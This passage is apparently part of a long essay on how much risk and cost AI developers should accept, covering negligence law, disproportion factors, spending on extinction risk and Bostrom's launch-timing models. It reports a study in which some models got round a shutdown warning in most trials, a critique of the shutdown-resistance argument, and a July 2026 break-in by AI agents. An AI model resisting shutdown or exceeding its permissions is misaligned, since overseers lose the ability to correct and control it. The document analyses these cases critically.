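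But Häggström's demand can be impossible to meet. No developer could prove that the chance of an accident is below 1 in 100 million, so requiring that proof would amount to banning the model. HSE divides the burden of proof more sensibly. Whoever wants to invoke precaution must first give a good reason to think that serious harm might occur. After that, a lack of evidence of danger doesn't count as evidence of safety, although it can be some reassurance if people search thoroughly and keep finding nothing. For AI, critics would have to explain how a disaster could happen, and the developer would then have to let competent people look for signs of it.

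### Doubts about the estimates

Sceptics argue that the case for catastrophe often fails even the first of those tests. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, examines the claim that people could not switch off a dangerous AI system because it would resist. The usual argument is that a system with almost any goal is more likely to achieve it if it keeps running. Thorstad replies that a system may have many goals, and some of them, such as respecting what people want, may favour allowing shutdown. The argument also has to cover situations in which continuing to run would cause a catastrophe. A catastrophe would defeat most of the goals a system might have, so those goals could easily give it a reason to stop.

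Thorstad is also unconvinced by the experiments. Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three of the models got round the shutdown between 88 and 95 percent of the time. When the researchers told the models to comply, the rate fell to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for OpenAI's o3. For Grok 4 it fell only to 72 percent, then to 2 percent when they said that the instruction took priority over everything else. A Google DeepMind team eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how they should let themselves be shut down. He adds that nothing harmful was at stake in the maths task, and that one study of one task can't support a prediction about catastrophes.

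These criticisms are fair, and they should lower the confidence of anyone whose estimate depends mainly on AI systems refusing to be switched off. But Thorstad argues only that the case needs more assumptions and evidence, not that the danger is negligible. His paper also doesn't cover disasters that happen before anyone tries to switch the system off, or that people cause deliberately with its help. The accident in the running example could be either kind. The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents showed that such systems can do serious damage nobody asked for, whether or not they would resist a shutdown.

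Doubts about an estimate also change a decision less than one might expect. Suppose a company thinks the sceptics are probably right. It is 90 percent confident that the chance of the accident is 1 in 100,000, and gives 10 percent to the view that it is 1 in 1,000. The average is

(0.9 × 1/100,000) + (0.1 × 1/1,000) ≈ 1/9,200

which is slightly worse than in the running example. Nearly all of it comes from the view the company thinks is probably wrong. If further evidence cut its confidence in that view from 10 percent to 1 percent, the average would fall to about 1 in 50,000, and the expected harm from $1.09 billion to about $200 million. So sceptics can make a large difference, but they have to make the pessimistic view very unlikely and not merely doubtful.

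Even a fairly optimistic estimate of the risk from the AI industry as a whole is well above the usual limits. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), Aaronson put the chance that the race to build generative AI will play a central part in human extinction at around 2 percent. Spread evenly over twenty years, that is a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year for each person, ten times what HSE tolerates for the public. Aaronson still favoured continuing with extreme caution, because he thought AI was at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity. If he is right, AI may not raise anyone's overall chance of dying, and a limit that counts only the deaths it causes would be misleading.

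## How much cost must be borne

A limit on risk does not determine how much a developer must give up to stay within it. In the running example, withholding the model costs $30 million for each expected death it prevents. Rules differ on whether the company must pay that much, because they differ on how much extra weight to give safety and whether to count the users' losses at all.

### Burden, probability and loss

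Ordinary cost-benefit analysis requires a precaution when its benefits exceed its costs. Judge Learned Hand gave American negligence law a compact version of this rule in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), after a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while the man in charge of it was away. Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the loss if it did (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is negligent if

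B < P × L

In the running example, the expected harm (P × L) is $1 billion and the cost of withholding (B) is $3 billion, so the test does not require the company to withhold. If a court counted only the company's own $1 billion cost as the burden, B would equal P × L, and the company would still not be negligent.

The Hand test allows no prerogative, because it counts a dollar lost by the company the same as a dollar lost by anyone else. It also doesn't depend on who created the danger, so anyone who thinks the company has a stricter duty than a bystander needs a rule that gives extra weight to safety.

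### Gross disproportion

British law requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". The leading case on what this means is *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), about whether a mine's owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. As the Health and Safety Executive explains the judgment, the owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice in money, time or trouble, and may omit the precaution only if the sacrifice is in "gross disproportion" to the risk. One of the judges added that the greater the risk, the less weight the sacrifice should get.

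Under HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist*, a company may leave out a measure if the ratio of its cost to its benefit is higher than a disproportion factor. In the running example, the cost is three times the benefit.

No court has fixed the factor. HSE's rules of thumb, from its evidence to the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, are a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public. *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* ("as low as reasonably practicable"), an October 2025 guide from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, repeats these figures. The UK Government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* describes a slightly different practice, in which the factor is 10 for an installation at the limit of what the regulator accepts and falls to 1 where the risk is broadly acceptable.

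The table shows how likely the accident must be, in chances per 100,000, before the company in the running example has to withhold its model. The actual chance is 10 in 100,000.

| Disproportion factor | Counting everyone's loss ($3 billion) | Counting only the company's loss ($1 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 5 |
| 3 | 10 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 3 | 1 |

When everyone's loss counts, the company may go ahead with the release at a factor of 2 but not at a factor of 10. The threshold is exactly 3.

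It is unclear which factor a British inspector would choose. Each person's risk is only 1 in 80 million, which suggests a factor of 2. But HSE also wants inspectors to consider how many people one accident could kill, because society minds one accident that kills ten people more than ten accidents that kill one each. A million deaths would push the factor towards 10 or beyond. HSE has no formula for this and tells its inspectors to argue each case on its circumstances.

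The second column matters because British regulators limit which costs count as part of the sacrifice. ONR, the nuclear regulator, lets an operator count its own lost profit, but not costs that fall outside its undertaking. Under that approach, the users' $2 billion is excluded and the ratio falls to 1, so the company must withhold under every factor in the table.

Leaving out the users may suit a regulator, which has limited authority, but it is hard to defend ethically because the users would lose $2 billion. It is harder to say whether their loss should be discounted as heavily as the company's. Suppose a factor of 10 applies only to the company, so that its $1 billion counts as $100 million. The users' $2 billion still exceeds the expected harm, so the company may release the model. With a factor of 10, the company must therefore withhold the model only if the users' losses are discounted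 too. One reason to discount them is that the users gain from the same danger and have no more right than the company to gain by endangering strangers. This reason is weaker for users such as hospitals, which may need the model to protect other people.

A disproportion factor has the opposite effect to a prerogative. With a prerogative of 10, the company could release the model until the chance of the accident passed 120 in 100,000, but with a disproportion factor of 10 it must withhold the model at 3 in 100,000. The first threshold is forty times the second, so it matters a great deal whether the company is declining to help strangers or putting them in danger.

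British regulators also refuse to consider whether a company can afford a safety measure. HSE's reason is that all companies should face the same standard. Under this rule, a developer could count the profit it would lose by withholding its model as a cost, but could not argue that the loss would bankrupt it. If it could, the companies with the weakest finances would have the most freedom to endanger people.

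### Cheaper measures and the limits of the rule

Whether a shutdown is obligatory can depend on whether it is compared with doing nothing or with a cheaper partial safeguard. Suppose the model is already in service, shutting it down would cost the same $3 billion, and a $200 million filter would halve the expected harm from $1 billion to $500 million. Compared with fitting the filter, a shutdown costs another $2.8 billion and prevents another $500 million of expected harm, a ratio of 5.6. Compared with doing nothing, it costs $3 billion and prevents $1 billion, a ratio of 3. If the company must bear costs of up to five times the expected harm prevented, it may fit the filter and keep the model running under the first comparison but must shut the model down under the second.

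HSE normally compares each option with the present situation and requires the one that leaves the least risk, unless its cost is grossly disproportionate. This holds even if another option is much cheaper and almost as safe. Taken literally, the rule favours the shutdown. If money were all that mattered, an economist would be right to object that the last $2.8 billion buys very little safety. But if the shutdown were compared with the safeguards already in place, the company could avoid an expensive duty by adding one cheap safeguard after another until the shutdown no longer looked worthwhile. That outcome would be good if the safeguards worked, but dangerous if the company had overestimated them.

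Under its guidance, HSE cannot block a business by rejecting a design the business needs to achieve its essential purpose. It can only ask how to make that design as safe as is reasonably practicable. A developer might argue that releasing powerful models is its essential purpose. HSE expects such cases to be rare because most businesses can achieve their purpose in several ways. A developer, for example, can usually restrict a model or test it for longer. But the rule was made for improving dangerous workplaces, and it may work better for requiring containment than for requiring a company to give up a product.

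The gross disproportion test may not last. *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, notes that a judge in *Quantum v Baker* called the test "an unjustified gloss" on the words of the statute. Lawyers disagree about whether that remark binds other courts. The UK Government review recommends replacing the test with one of proportionality, which would also consider whether a measure might prevent a desirable activity. According to the review, operators now pay for negligible gains. For example, the designers of one reactor added expensive air filters that cut emissions by a ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit.

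The UK government is acting on all the review's recommendations and expects to finish by the end of 2027, according to NEI Magazine's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation*. In a statement to Parliament, ministers also promised an expert panel on how regulators judge which risks are tolerable. If proportionality came to mean a factor of 1 and counted the users' loss, the company in the running example could release its model.

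The review's complaint is strongest when a government is deciding how to spend a fixed safety budget, because the $30 million spent to avert one expected death could save more lives elsewhere. It is weaker against a company, because a company that chose not to withhold its model would not give the $3 billion to hospitals instead.

### What a risk of extinction would justify

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis can also require very large sacrifices if the danger is large enough. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, notes that Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when they faced a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. He then considers a 1 percent chance that AI kills everyone. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding that risk is worth $100,000 to each American, more than the country's annual GDP per person.

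To work out how much to spend, Jones, an economist, asks when another dollar of safety would be worth less than the consumption it replaces. His answer is that people should spend until

spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Jones first takes a cautious figure of 0.01, so that a 1 percent increase in spending reduces the risk by a hundredth of 1 percent. He measures the value of life in years of consumption. The average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so $10 million is worth about 180 years of it. With a risk of 1 percent, the right-hand side is

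0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

and the country should spend at least about 1.8 percent of GDP on reducing the risk.

This is only a rough lower bound, because the effectiveness of spending depends on how much people are already spending. In his full model, Jones assumes that half the risk is unavoidable, that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the rest, and that the danger arrives after ten years. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

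Most of the jump from 1.8 to 15.8 percent comes from effectiveness. At the best level of spending, a 1 percent increase reduces the risk by 0.275 percent instead of 0.01 percent. The value of life falls to about 103 years of consumption, because people will have fewer years left when the danger arrives, later benefits count for less, and each dollar matters more to people who are already consuming less. The right-hand side becomes

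0.275 × 0.67% × 103 ≈ 19%

Spending is then 19 parts for every 100 parts of consumption, or about 16 percent of the total.

Jones varies the assumptions one at a time. If the initial risk is 0.5 percent, the best level of spending falls to 8.3 percent of GDP. If spending could eliminate at most a fifth of the risk, the best level falls to 5.9 percent. If people also care about one future generation as large as the present population, it rises to 29.5 percent. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen values, including risks from zero to 2 percent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP across the simulations, but it was zero in 33.1 percent of them.

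Spending is not worthwhile when the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. In Jones's main case, the first dollar buys about $3 worth. It would buy only 60 cents' worth if spending were five times less effective, and only 30 cents' worth if the initial risk were 0.1 percent. The company in the running example would get about 33 cents' worth of safety for each dollar it lost by withholding the model, so on Jones's reasoning it should release it. Jones's high figures come from a far greater risk to each person than in the example.

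Nobody knows how effective the spending would be, because there is no record of what a trillion dollars of safety research achieves. Jones's simulations treat a wide range of values for effectiveness as equally likely, which doesn't reduce the uncertainty, so their average of 8.1 percent is weak evidence about the right amount. The more useful result is that ordinary assumptions about the value of life can justify very high spending without giving any weight to future generations, as long as the risk is near 1 percent and money can reduce it appreciably.

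### Spending on safety and giving up AI

Jones models spending on safety but not the loss from leaving AI unused. In his model, people's income stays the same however much they spend on safety, so making AI safer never reduces its benefits. Stopping a system, by contrast, reduces danger by giving up what the system would have produced. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, the economist Lashkari doubts that safety spending can be separated from such losses, because most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how AI develops.

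The 4 percent of GDP that Americans lost in the pandemic came mainly from giving up shopping, travel and work, which is more like stopping AI projects than like research on vaccines. Jones's figures can still give a rough idea of how much a stop could cost and still be worthwhile. In his main case, removing a 1 percent risk of extinction is worth about 1.2 years of income to each person. If halting the most dangerous AI projects reduced everyone's income by 1 percent for ten years, it would cost a tenth of a year's income and would be worthwhile if it removed more than a twelfth of that risk. If it reduced incomes by 20 percent over the same period, it would cost two years' income and would not be worthwhile even if it removed the whole risk.

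The second case is possible if AI would otherwise make people much richer. Jones's 15.8 percent estimate also leaves out any lives that AI would save, which he had considered in a 2024 paper on how much risk faster growth might justify. It is therefore not the share of GDP that people should give up by stopping AI. It does suggest that expense is a poor reason for a company to refuse a cheap way to reduce a risk of extinction.

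### A package of precautions

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply cost-benefit analysis to particular measures. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates the risk over the next hundred years at 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for nuclear war. Shulman and Thornley calculate from these estimates that an American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade.

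They then propose a package of measures that they expect to cost the US government less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume that it would reduce the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, and value this reduction as follows:

1. The world has fewer than nine billion people, so a catastrophe that kills five billion gives each American at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying.
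2. Reducing the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 points therefore reduces each American's chance of dying by about 0.055 points.
3. Among 330 million Americans, that saves about 181,500 lives on average.
4. At $7 million each, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation then used, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
5. Shulman and Thornley assume that the benefit comes only after ten years. Discounted at 7 percent a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

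The package passes the cost-benefit test, since its benefits of $646 billion exceed its cost of $400 billion, even though every assumption about the value of the lives is low. With a reduction of 0.5 points, $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3 percent, the benefits are more than twenty times the cost. About 80 percent of the years of life saved would belong to Americans alive today, so the package would pass even if future generations were given no weight.

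The weakest figure is the estimate that the package would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley support it by asking readers to imagine thousands of worlds like ours and agree that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. Many readers will find that plausible, but it is a judgement. On their cautious assumptions, the package would fail the cost-benefit test if it reduced the risk by less than about 0.06 percentage points.

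The package also doesn't include stopping any AI system. Of roughly $320 billion in itemised costs, about $300 billion goes on defences against pandemics, and at most $10 billion on AI safety research and governance. The result supports much more prevention by governments, but it doesn't show that they should pay for withholding AI systems. The same arithmetic could support a stop that reduced the risk by 0.1 percentage points and cost Americans less than $646 billion, including the benefits of AI they would lose. A developer or government would have to show that the stop achieved that reduction.

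### Ten million years of delay

*Longtermists* give great weight to making the distant future go well, and many of them think that extinction would be terrible mainly because it would prevent future generations from existing. This reasoning can require far greater sacrifices than Jones or Shulman and Thornley do. In 2003, Bostrom concluded that safety should take priority over speed in developing technology, even though he estimated that every second of delay in settling nearby galaxies loses more than ten trillion potential human lives.

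His reason was that galaxies last for billions of years. If people could use them for one billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose 1 percent of that time. Extinction would lose all of it, so reducing the chance of extinction by one percentage point is worth

1% × 1 billion years = 10 million years

of delay, and more if the galaxies last longer. Bostrom inferred that a utilitarian who wants as many good lives as possible should put safety far ahead of speed.

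Applied to the running example, this reasoning makes the $3 billion almost irrelevant. Suppose an accident that killed a million people had a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a chain of events that ended in extinction. Releasing the model would then carry a 1 in 10 million risk of extinction. By Bostrom's calculation, avoiding that risk would be worth delaying all of civilisation by a hundred years. Withholding one model would delay civilisation far less, so the company would have to withhold it even if the cost were thousands of times higher.

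The same reasoning would instead require the company to release the model if it were slightly more likely to prevent extinction than to cause it, for example by helping researchers detect new diseases. The company would have to do so even though the accident might kill a million people. So the decision would depend on comparing two tiny probabilities that nobody can estimate well, and the foreseeable deaths would hardly affect it.

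Shulman and Thornley describe what a government would do if it treated the absence of future generations as an overwhelming moral loss. It might pay researchers to abandon technologies that carried even a very small risk of extinction. It might build underground colonies whose residents were permanently cut off from the world, so that they could rebuild civilisation after a disaster. It would raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and the arts to pay for these measures. Very cautious regulation could also deprive people of new cures. Voters would reject this programme, and Shulman and Thornley conclude that longtermists should ask governments only for measures that pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, plus whatever citizens are willing to pay for the sake of future people. A contribution of $5 a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion a year.

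They argue that longtermists would lose little by this compromise, because the best precautions are cheap enough to pass the ordinary test, and each further precaution achieves less. Suppose an engineered disease has a 10 percent chance of starting to spread and, if it does, a 10 percent chance of destroying civilisation, for a total risk of 1 percent. Safer laboratories would halve the first chance, and early detection would halve the second. Either measure alone removes half a percentage point of risk, but adding the other removes only a further quarter of a point.

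This argument is convincing for laboratories and early detection, but less so for AI. A worldwide halt would cost far more than safety research, yet if research failed to make AI safe, a halt might be the only measure that removed most of the danger. An ordinary cost-benefit test could then reject a halt that longtermists thought essential, and they would give up a great deal by accepting the compromise.

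Voters' refusal to accept a sacrifice also doesn't show that it is optional, since voters have rejected many things that justice required. Their refusal gives elected governments a reason not to impose the sacrifice, but a company's directors don't need a popular vote to withhold their own model. The better objection for directors is to the premise that extinction is worse because it prevents future people from existing. Many people doubt that failing to create a happy person wrongs anybody, and if extinction is bad only for people who already exist, a long delay that leads to those people's deaths is no longer a small sacrifice.

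### What the money values leave out

Researchers often base the value of a statistical life on risks of about 1 in 10,000, as Shulman and Thornley explain, and sometimes infer it from the extra wages in dangerous jobs. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a risk of that size may be unable to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent risk, let alone $5 million to avoid a 50 percent one. Jones partly allows for the fact that willingness to pay doesn't rise in proportion to risk. In his main case, a simple proportional calculation puts the recommended spending at 40 percent of GDP. The figure falls to 15.8 percent once he accounts for each further cut in consumption being harder to bear and each further dollar spent achieving less.

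The running example has the opposite problem. Its risk of 1 in 80 million per person is 8,000 times smaller than 1 in 10,000, and most people would probably pay nothing to avoid it. If the method used that answer, it would value the expected harm at zero, although the release would still cause 100 expected deaths. It is better to keep the price per death fixed, but that is a moral decision to count every death, and it doesn't follow from how people spend their money.

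Adding up individual deaths may also understate a catastrophe. Lashkari asks whether human extinction is the same as the death of every individual, and whether society should give extra weight to the worst case when it doesn't know the probabilities. Suppose the evidence puts the chance of the accident between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. A decision-maker who used the worst figure in that range would put the expected harm at $10 billion and require the company to withhold the system. This is reasonable when the ignorance is honest, but it would give critics of a release a reason to widen the range.

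The totals also depend on whose lives are counted and what dollar value each life is given. Governments often count only their own citizens. In the running example, about 4 of the 100 expected deaths would be American. Preventing those 4 would be valued at about $41 million, so a US agency that ignored the other deaths would have little reason to stop the release. Shulman and Thornley think there is a case for counting foreigners, as the Biden administration did when it estimated the damage from carbon dioxide. They add that a measure too expensive for one country may be worthwhile for a group of countries that share the cost.

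Valuing foreigners' lives by what they themselves would pay to reduce their risk of death creates another problem, because poor people can pay less. The research that Lashkari cites suggests that the value of a statistical life rises by 0.5 to 1 percent when income rises by 1 percent. For a person with a tenth of an average American's income, the value would be $1 million at the upper figure and about $3.2 million at the lower, instead of $10 million. If all the victims were that poor, the expected harm in the running example would fall from $1 billion to between $100 million and $320 million. A company could then reduce its duty by moving the danger from a rich country to a poor one. Using $10 million for everybody avoids this, but the figure then no longer reflects what each person would pay.

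Some critics go further and deny that any amount of money can outweigh a person's right not to be killed. Suppose the company knew that releasing the model would certainly kill 100 particular people. The expected deaths would be the same as before, and the net benefit of release would again be $2 billion. Nearly everyone would say that the company must not release it. The Hand test gives no reason to treat the two cases differently, so it cannot be a complete account of when harming people is wrong.

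But an absolute right against any risk of death, however small, would forbid even driving. If the right covers only serious risks to a particular person, a 1 in 80 million risk may not violate it, even when a million people could die at once. The most plausible position is that rights limit the risk a company may impose on any one person, and that below this limit costs matter but carry less weight than the danger. This is close to British practice, where the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) does not let a cost-benefit analysis justify an intolerable risk.

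A rule that caps the cost has the opposite fault, because a large enough cost always cancels the duty. This is clearly wrong if the cap is a fixed sum. With a cap of $2 billion, the company could release its model whenever withholding it would lose more than that, even if the model had a 1 in 10 chance of killing a million people. A disproportion factor works better because the cap rises with the danger. At those odds, the expected harm is $1 trillion, so a factor of 10 would require the company to bear a loss of up to $10 trillion, which is more than any company could lose.

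At the original risk of 1 in 10,000, however, a disproportion factor of 10 sets the cap at $10 billion, so the company must withhold a model worth $3 billion but may release an equally dangerous one worth $12 billion. This might be right if the extra $9 billion went to patients as better treatment, since the benefit would be much greater. If it were all profit, the company would be allowed to endanger strangers because it charged more. A disproportion factor is easier to defend if the company's profit counts only up to some limit, while benefits to people in real need count in full.

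The other way to avoid this result is to set a level of danger above which expense is no excuse for continuing to operate. When ONR judges a facility's risk intolerable, it expects the operator to stop unless there is no safer alternative. A hospital system could meet that exception if switching it off would kill more patients than leaving it on, but high profits alone could not qualify a model.

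## The lives lost by waiting

In the running example, users lose money and convenience when the model is withheld. If AI could also cure diseases, some people would die waiting for it, and a long stop might cause more deaths than it prevented. Such a stop might then be forbidden rather than optional.

Bostrom's 2003 case for millions of years of delay counted everyone who might ever live, but his *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) counts only people alive now and reaches a very different answer. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could prevent most of those deaths. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who might die in surgery but will soon die without it.

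### The surgery argument

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, he supposes that medicine will hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy person in their early twenties, about 0.07 percent a year. At that rate people would live for another 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years, on average. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

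(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means that x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent.

The limit is much lower if success brings less. If people would have 60 years left after a successful launch instead of 1,400, the condition is

(1 − x) × 60 > 40

and x must be below 1 − 40/60, or about 33 percent. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, they would count as 120, and the limit would rise to 67 percent.

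These limits come from comparing a launch now with no launch ever, which leaves out the option of launching later. A patient facing an operation with a 90 percent death rate would ask whether it might be safer next year.

### How long to wait

Bostrom's second model lets people wait while researchers make AI safer. Let P be the current chance that a launch kills everyone, and r the rate at which research reduces it. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before a launch (1/40, or 2.5 percent) and m₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400). Waiting a little longer raises life expectancy as long as

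r × P > m₀ × (1 − P) − m₁

The left side is the improvement in the chance of success, and the right side is the loss from deaths during the wait. The right side includes the factor 1 − P because people who die waiting would have gained from a launch only if it had succeeded. The small last term is a credit for the time survivors live through before the launch.

The best time to launch is when the two sides are equal, at

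P = (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

Suppose research cuts the risk by 5 percent of its current level each year, so that r is about 0.051. People should then launch once the risk has fallen to 32 percent. If it starts at 50 percent, that takes about nine years. The formula gives these delays:

| Yearly cut in the risk | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | 31 years |
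| 5% | none | 8.8 years | 21 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

When the risk is 50 percent, the longest delays are justified if researchers reduce it at an intermediate rate. At 1 percent a year, waiting lowers the risk by only half a percentage point in the first year, while 2.5 percent of people die. At 90 percent a year, researchers remove nearly all the danger in under two years, so further delay gains little. At 5 or 10 percent a year, each year of waiting still reduces the risk enough to justify another. A long delay also makes sense at slow rates when a launch would almost certainly fail, because people who die waiting then lose very little.

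The model exaggerates the loss of life from a short delay, though. Its death rate of 2.5 percent would mean 200 million deaths a year, but 170,000 people die each day, which is 62 million a year, or about 0.8 percent of the population. Most people alive today have decades left to live. At the actual death rate, and with research cutting the risk by 5 percent a year, people should launch when the risk is about 12 percent, not 32 percent. If the risk started at 20 percent, they should wait several years, whereas under the original model they should launch at once.

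Bostrom also drops the assumption that safety research advances steadily. Until developers build a superintelligent system, researchers can study only its predecessors. Once it exists, he expects weeks or months of very rapid safety progress, then about a year of fast progress, and slower gains after that. A pause would therefore achieve the most just after developers build the system and before they deploy it widely. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many versions of the model, the best pause lasts months or a few years, and in some it is best to speed up development first.

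This advice assumes that a finished system does no harm before its launch. The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents happened during testing, so a pause at that stage may be more dangerous than it is in the model. The burst of safety progress is also a guess. Researchers plausibly learn more from the real system than from its predecessors, but nobody has measured how much more.

### Three premises

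The argument that a long stop would be wrong runs as follows:

1. Only effects on people who are alive now count.
2. If superintelligence doesn't kill everyone, it will greatly lengthen their lives, and nothing else is likely to.
3. We should do whatever gives them the most expected years of life.
4. A long stop would give them fewer expected years than a launch after a short pause.
5. So a long stop would be wrong.

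The timing model supports the fourth step only for some estimates of the risk. Someone who puts the current risk at 95 percent and expects slow progress should favour waiting decades, even if they accept the first three premises.

### People who do not exist yet

The first premise is a strict form of the person-affecting view. This view can give all eight billion living people equal weight, so it isn't selfish, and many people agree that nobody is wronged by never being born. But it implies that human extinction is no worse than the deaths of the people it kills. On this view, there would be little to regret if everyone alive became infertile and lived happily to old age.

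The calculation can give future generations some weight without letting them dominate. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, the best delay would rise only from about nine years to about ten if people valued humanity's survival as much as 140 extra years of life each. It would rise to about 25 years if they valued it as much as 1,400 extra years each. Bostrom's conclusion can therefore hold if concern for future generations is modest, but not if it is strong.

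Bostrom leaves the analysis that includes future people for later work. He has told critics that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He thinks it might be one part of a more complex morality, and that it helps to work out what each part implies. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström calls the paper's restriction to one perspective "a kind of deniability clause". He fears that policymakers will act on the calculations while Bostrom disowns them.

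Working out the consequences of a view one doesn't fully hold is normal in philosophy, and the paper says that its analysis doesn't by itself support any policy. But if the person-affecting view is only one part of morality, the argument shows only that this part counts against a long stop. Showing that it outweighs the other parts would take a further argument, which the paper doesn't give.

### What success would bring

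The argument may hold even for people who doubt that AI will extend life, because even a small chance of such a large gain counts for a lot. Suppose a successful launch has only a 10 percent chance of letting people live 1,400 years, and that otherwise they have their usual 40. The average is 176 years, so launching still beats never launching if the risk is below 77 percent.

People may not need superintelligence to get better medicine. Bostrom accepts that better medicine from another source would justify a much longer wait. If we became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90 percent within five years, he thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching superintelligence, since most people alive now could expect to live to see it. Less powerful AI might help find such treatments, so a stop that covered only the most dangerous systems could let medical research continue,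 which would remove much of the case against stopping.

The simple calculation also treats every outcome in which people survive as a success. Survivors could be worse off than they are today if a small group used superintelligence to dominate everyone else. However, Bostrom points out that a system with the wrong goals might not kill everyone, so the chance of extinction may be lower than the chance of losing control.

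The argument is very hard to apply to a single model, because it can make withholding the model either forbidden or obligatory depending on guesses about tiny delays. The release in the running example would cause 100 expected deaths. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 100 people die every 51 seconds, so if withholding the model delayed the end of most deaths by one minute, more people would die than were saved. But releasing the model could also cause a delay, since an accident that killed a million people would probably lead governments to restrict AI. If those restrictions set medicine back by a year, a 1 in 10,000 chance of the accident would mean an average delay of 53 minutes, or about 6,200 more deaths.

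### Whether expected years decide

The 97 percent limit depends on valuing the thousandth year of life as much as the next one. Bostrom's later models relax this assumption by discounting future years. If each year counts for 3 percent less than the year before, the 40 years people have now are worth about 18, and 1,400 years are worth about 33. The limit for launching now rather than never drops from 97 to 44 percent. If there is also only a 10 percent chance that success extends life, the limit drops to 7 percent. The limit would be 72 percent, with the same discounting, if life after a successful launch were certain to be both long and twice as good.

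People may also be unwilling to gamble with the life they have. Few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them. Bostrom allows for this with a formula, taken from research on health choices, in which each extra year adds less value than the one before. Combined with the 3 percent discount, and assuming no improvement in the quality of life, the formula lowers the limit to about 35 percent.

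Häggström doubts that any such formula captures what people want. He expects that an ordinary person would reject even a 1 percent risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for the chance to live to 1,000. He calls it paternalism to override that answer by claiming to know people's true interests better than they do. He cites no survey, so his prediction may be wrong, but the burden of proof is on those who would run the risk. People who refuse may also be thinking of their children, or of humanity's future, which a count of expected years of life leaves out.

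Bostrom writes in a footnote that the risk can represent either the chance that everyone dies or the expected share of the population that dies, which opens his argument to another objection. Suppose a plan would kill 97 percent of people for certain so that the other 3 percent could live for 1,400 years. Without the plan, eight billion people with 40 years each would have 320 billion years of life between them. With it, the 240 million survivors would have 336 billion. If expected years of life are the only measure, the plan is an improvement, but almost everybody would call it an atrocity.

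One of Bostrom's answers is that the simple model shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, not what risk is acceptable, and that the later models are more cautious. This is true, but launching can still be the best choice in those models at a 32 percent risk, and few people would agree to kill 32 percent of humanity for the benefit of the rest. Another answer is that killing some people to benefit the rest produces extreme inequality between the survivors and the dead. That is a real difference, but equality hardly makes extinction better, and extinction leaves nobody to carry on.

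He also says that killing people by lottery may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers are the same. This is his best answer, but it doesn't help a developer much, because a developer that launches a dangerous system is creating the danger, not merely allowing progress.

However, treating causing deaths as worse than failing to prevent them doesn't always change the result. Suppose each year of life a launch takes away counts ten times as much as a year it adds. If success gives people 1,400 years of life, the highest acceptable risk of the launch killing them falls from 97 percent to 77 percent. If it gives them 60 years, the limit falls from 33 percent to about 5 percent. The dispute between Bostrom and his critics therefore depends largely on how much life a successful launch would add.

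### One operation for everybody

A surgical patient decides for himself, and only he dies if the operation goes wrong. If one group launches superintelligence, which Bostrom compares to surgery, it also imposes the risk on people who would have refused, including children.

People's interests differ too. Suppose that success would add 20 years to everyone's life. A young woman with 60 years left would gain expected years of life from a launch only if the risk of death were below 25 percent. For an old man with eight years left, the limit is 71 percent. Bostrom accepts that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch than the young and comfortable. He adds that many moral views give extra weight to the worst off, which would favour an earlier launch. But a larger benefit for the old man doesn't obviously entitle him to gamble with the young woman's life.

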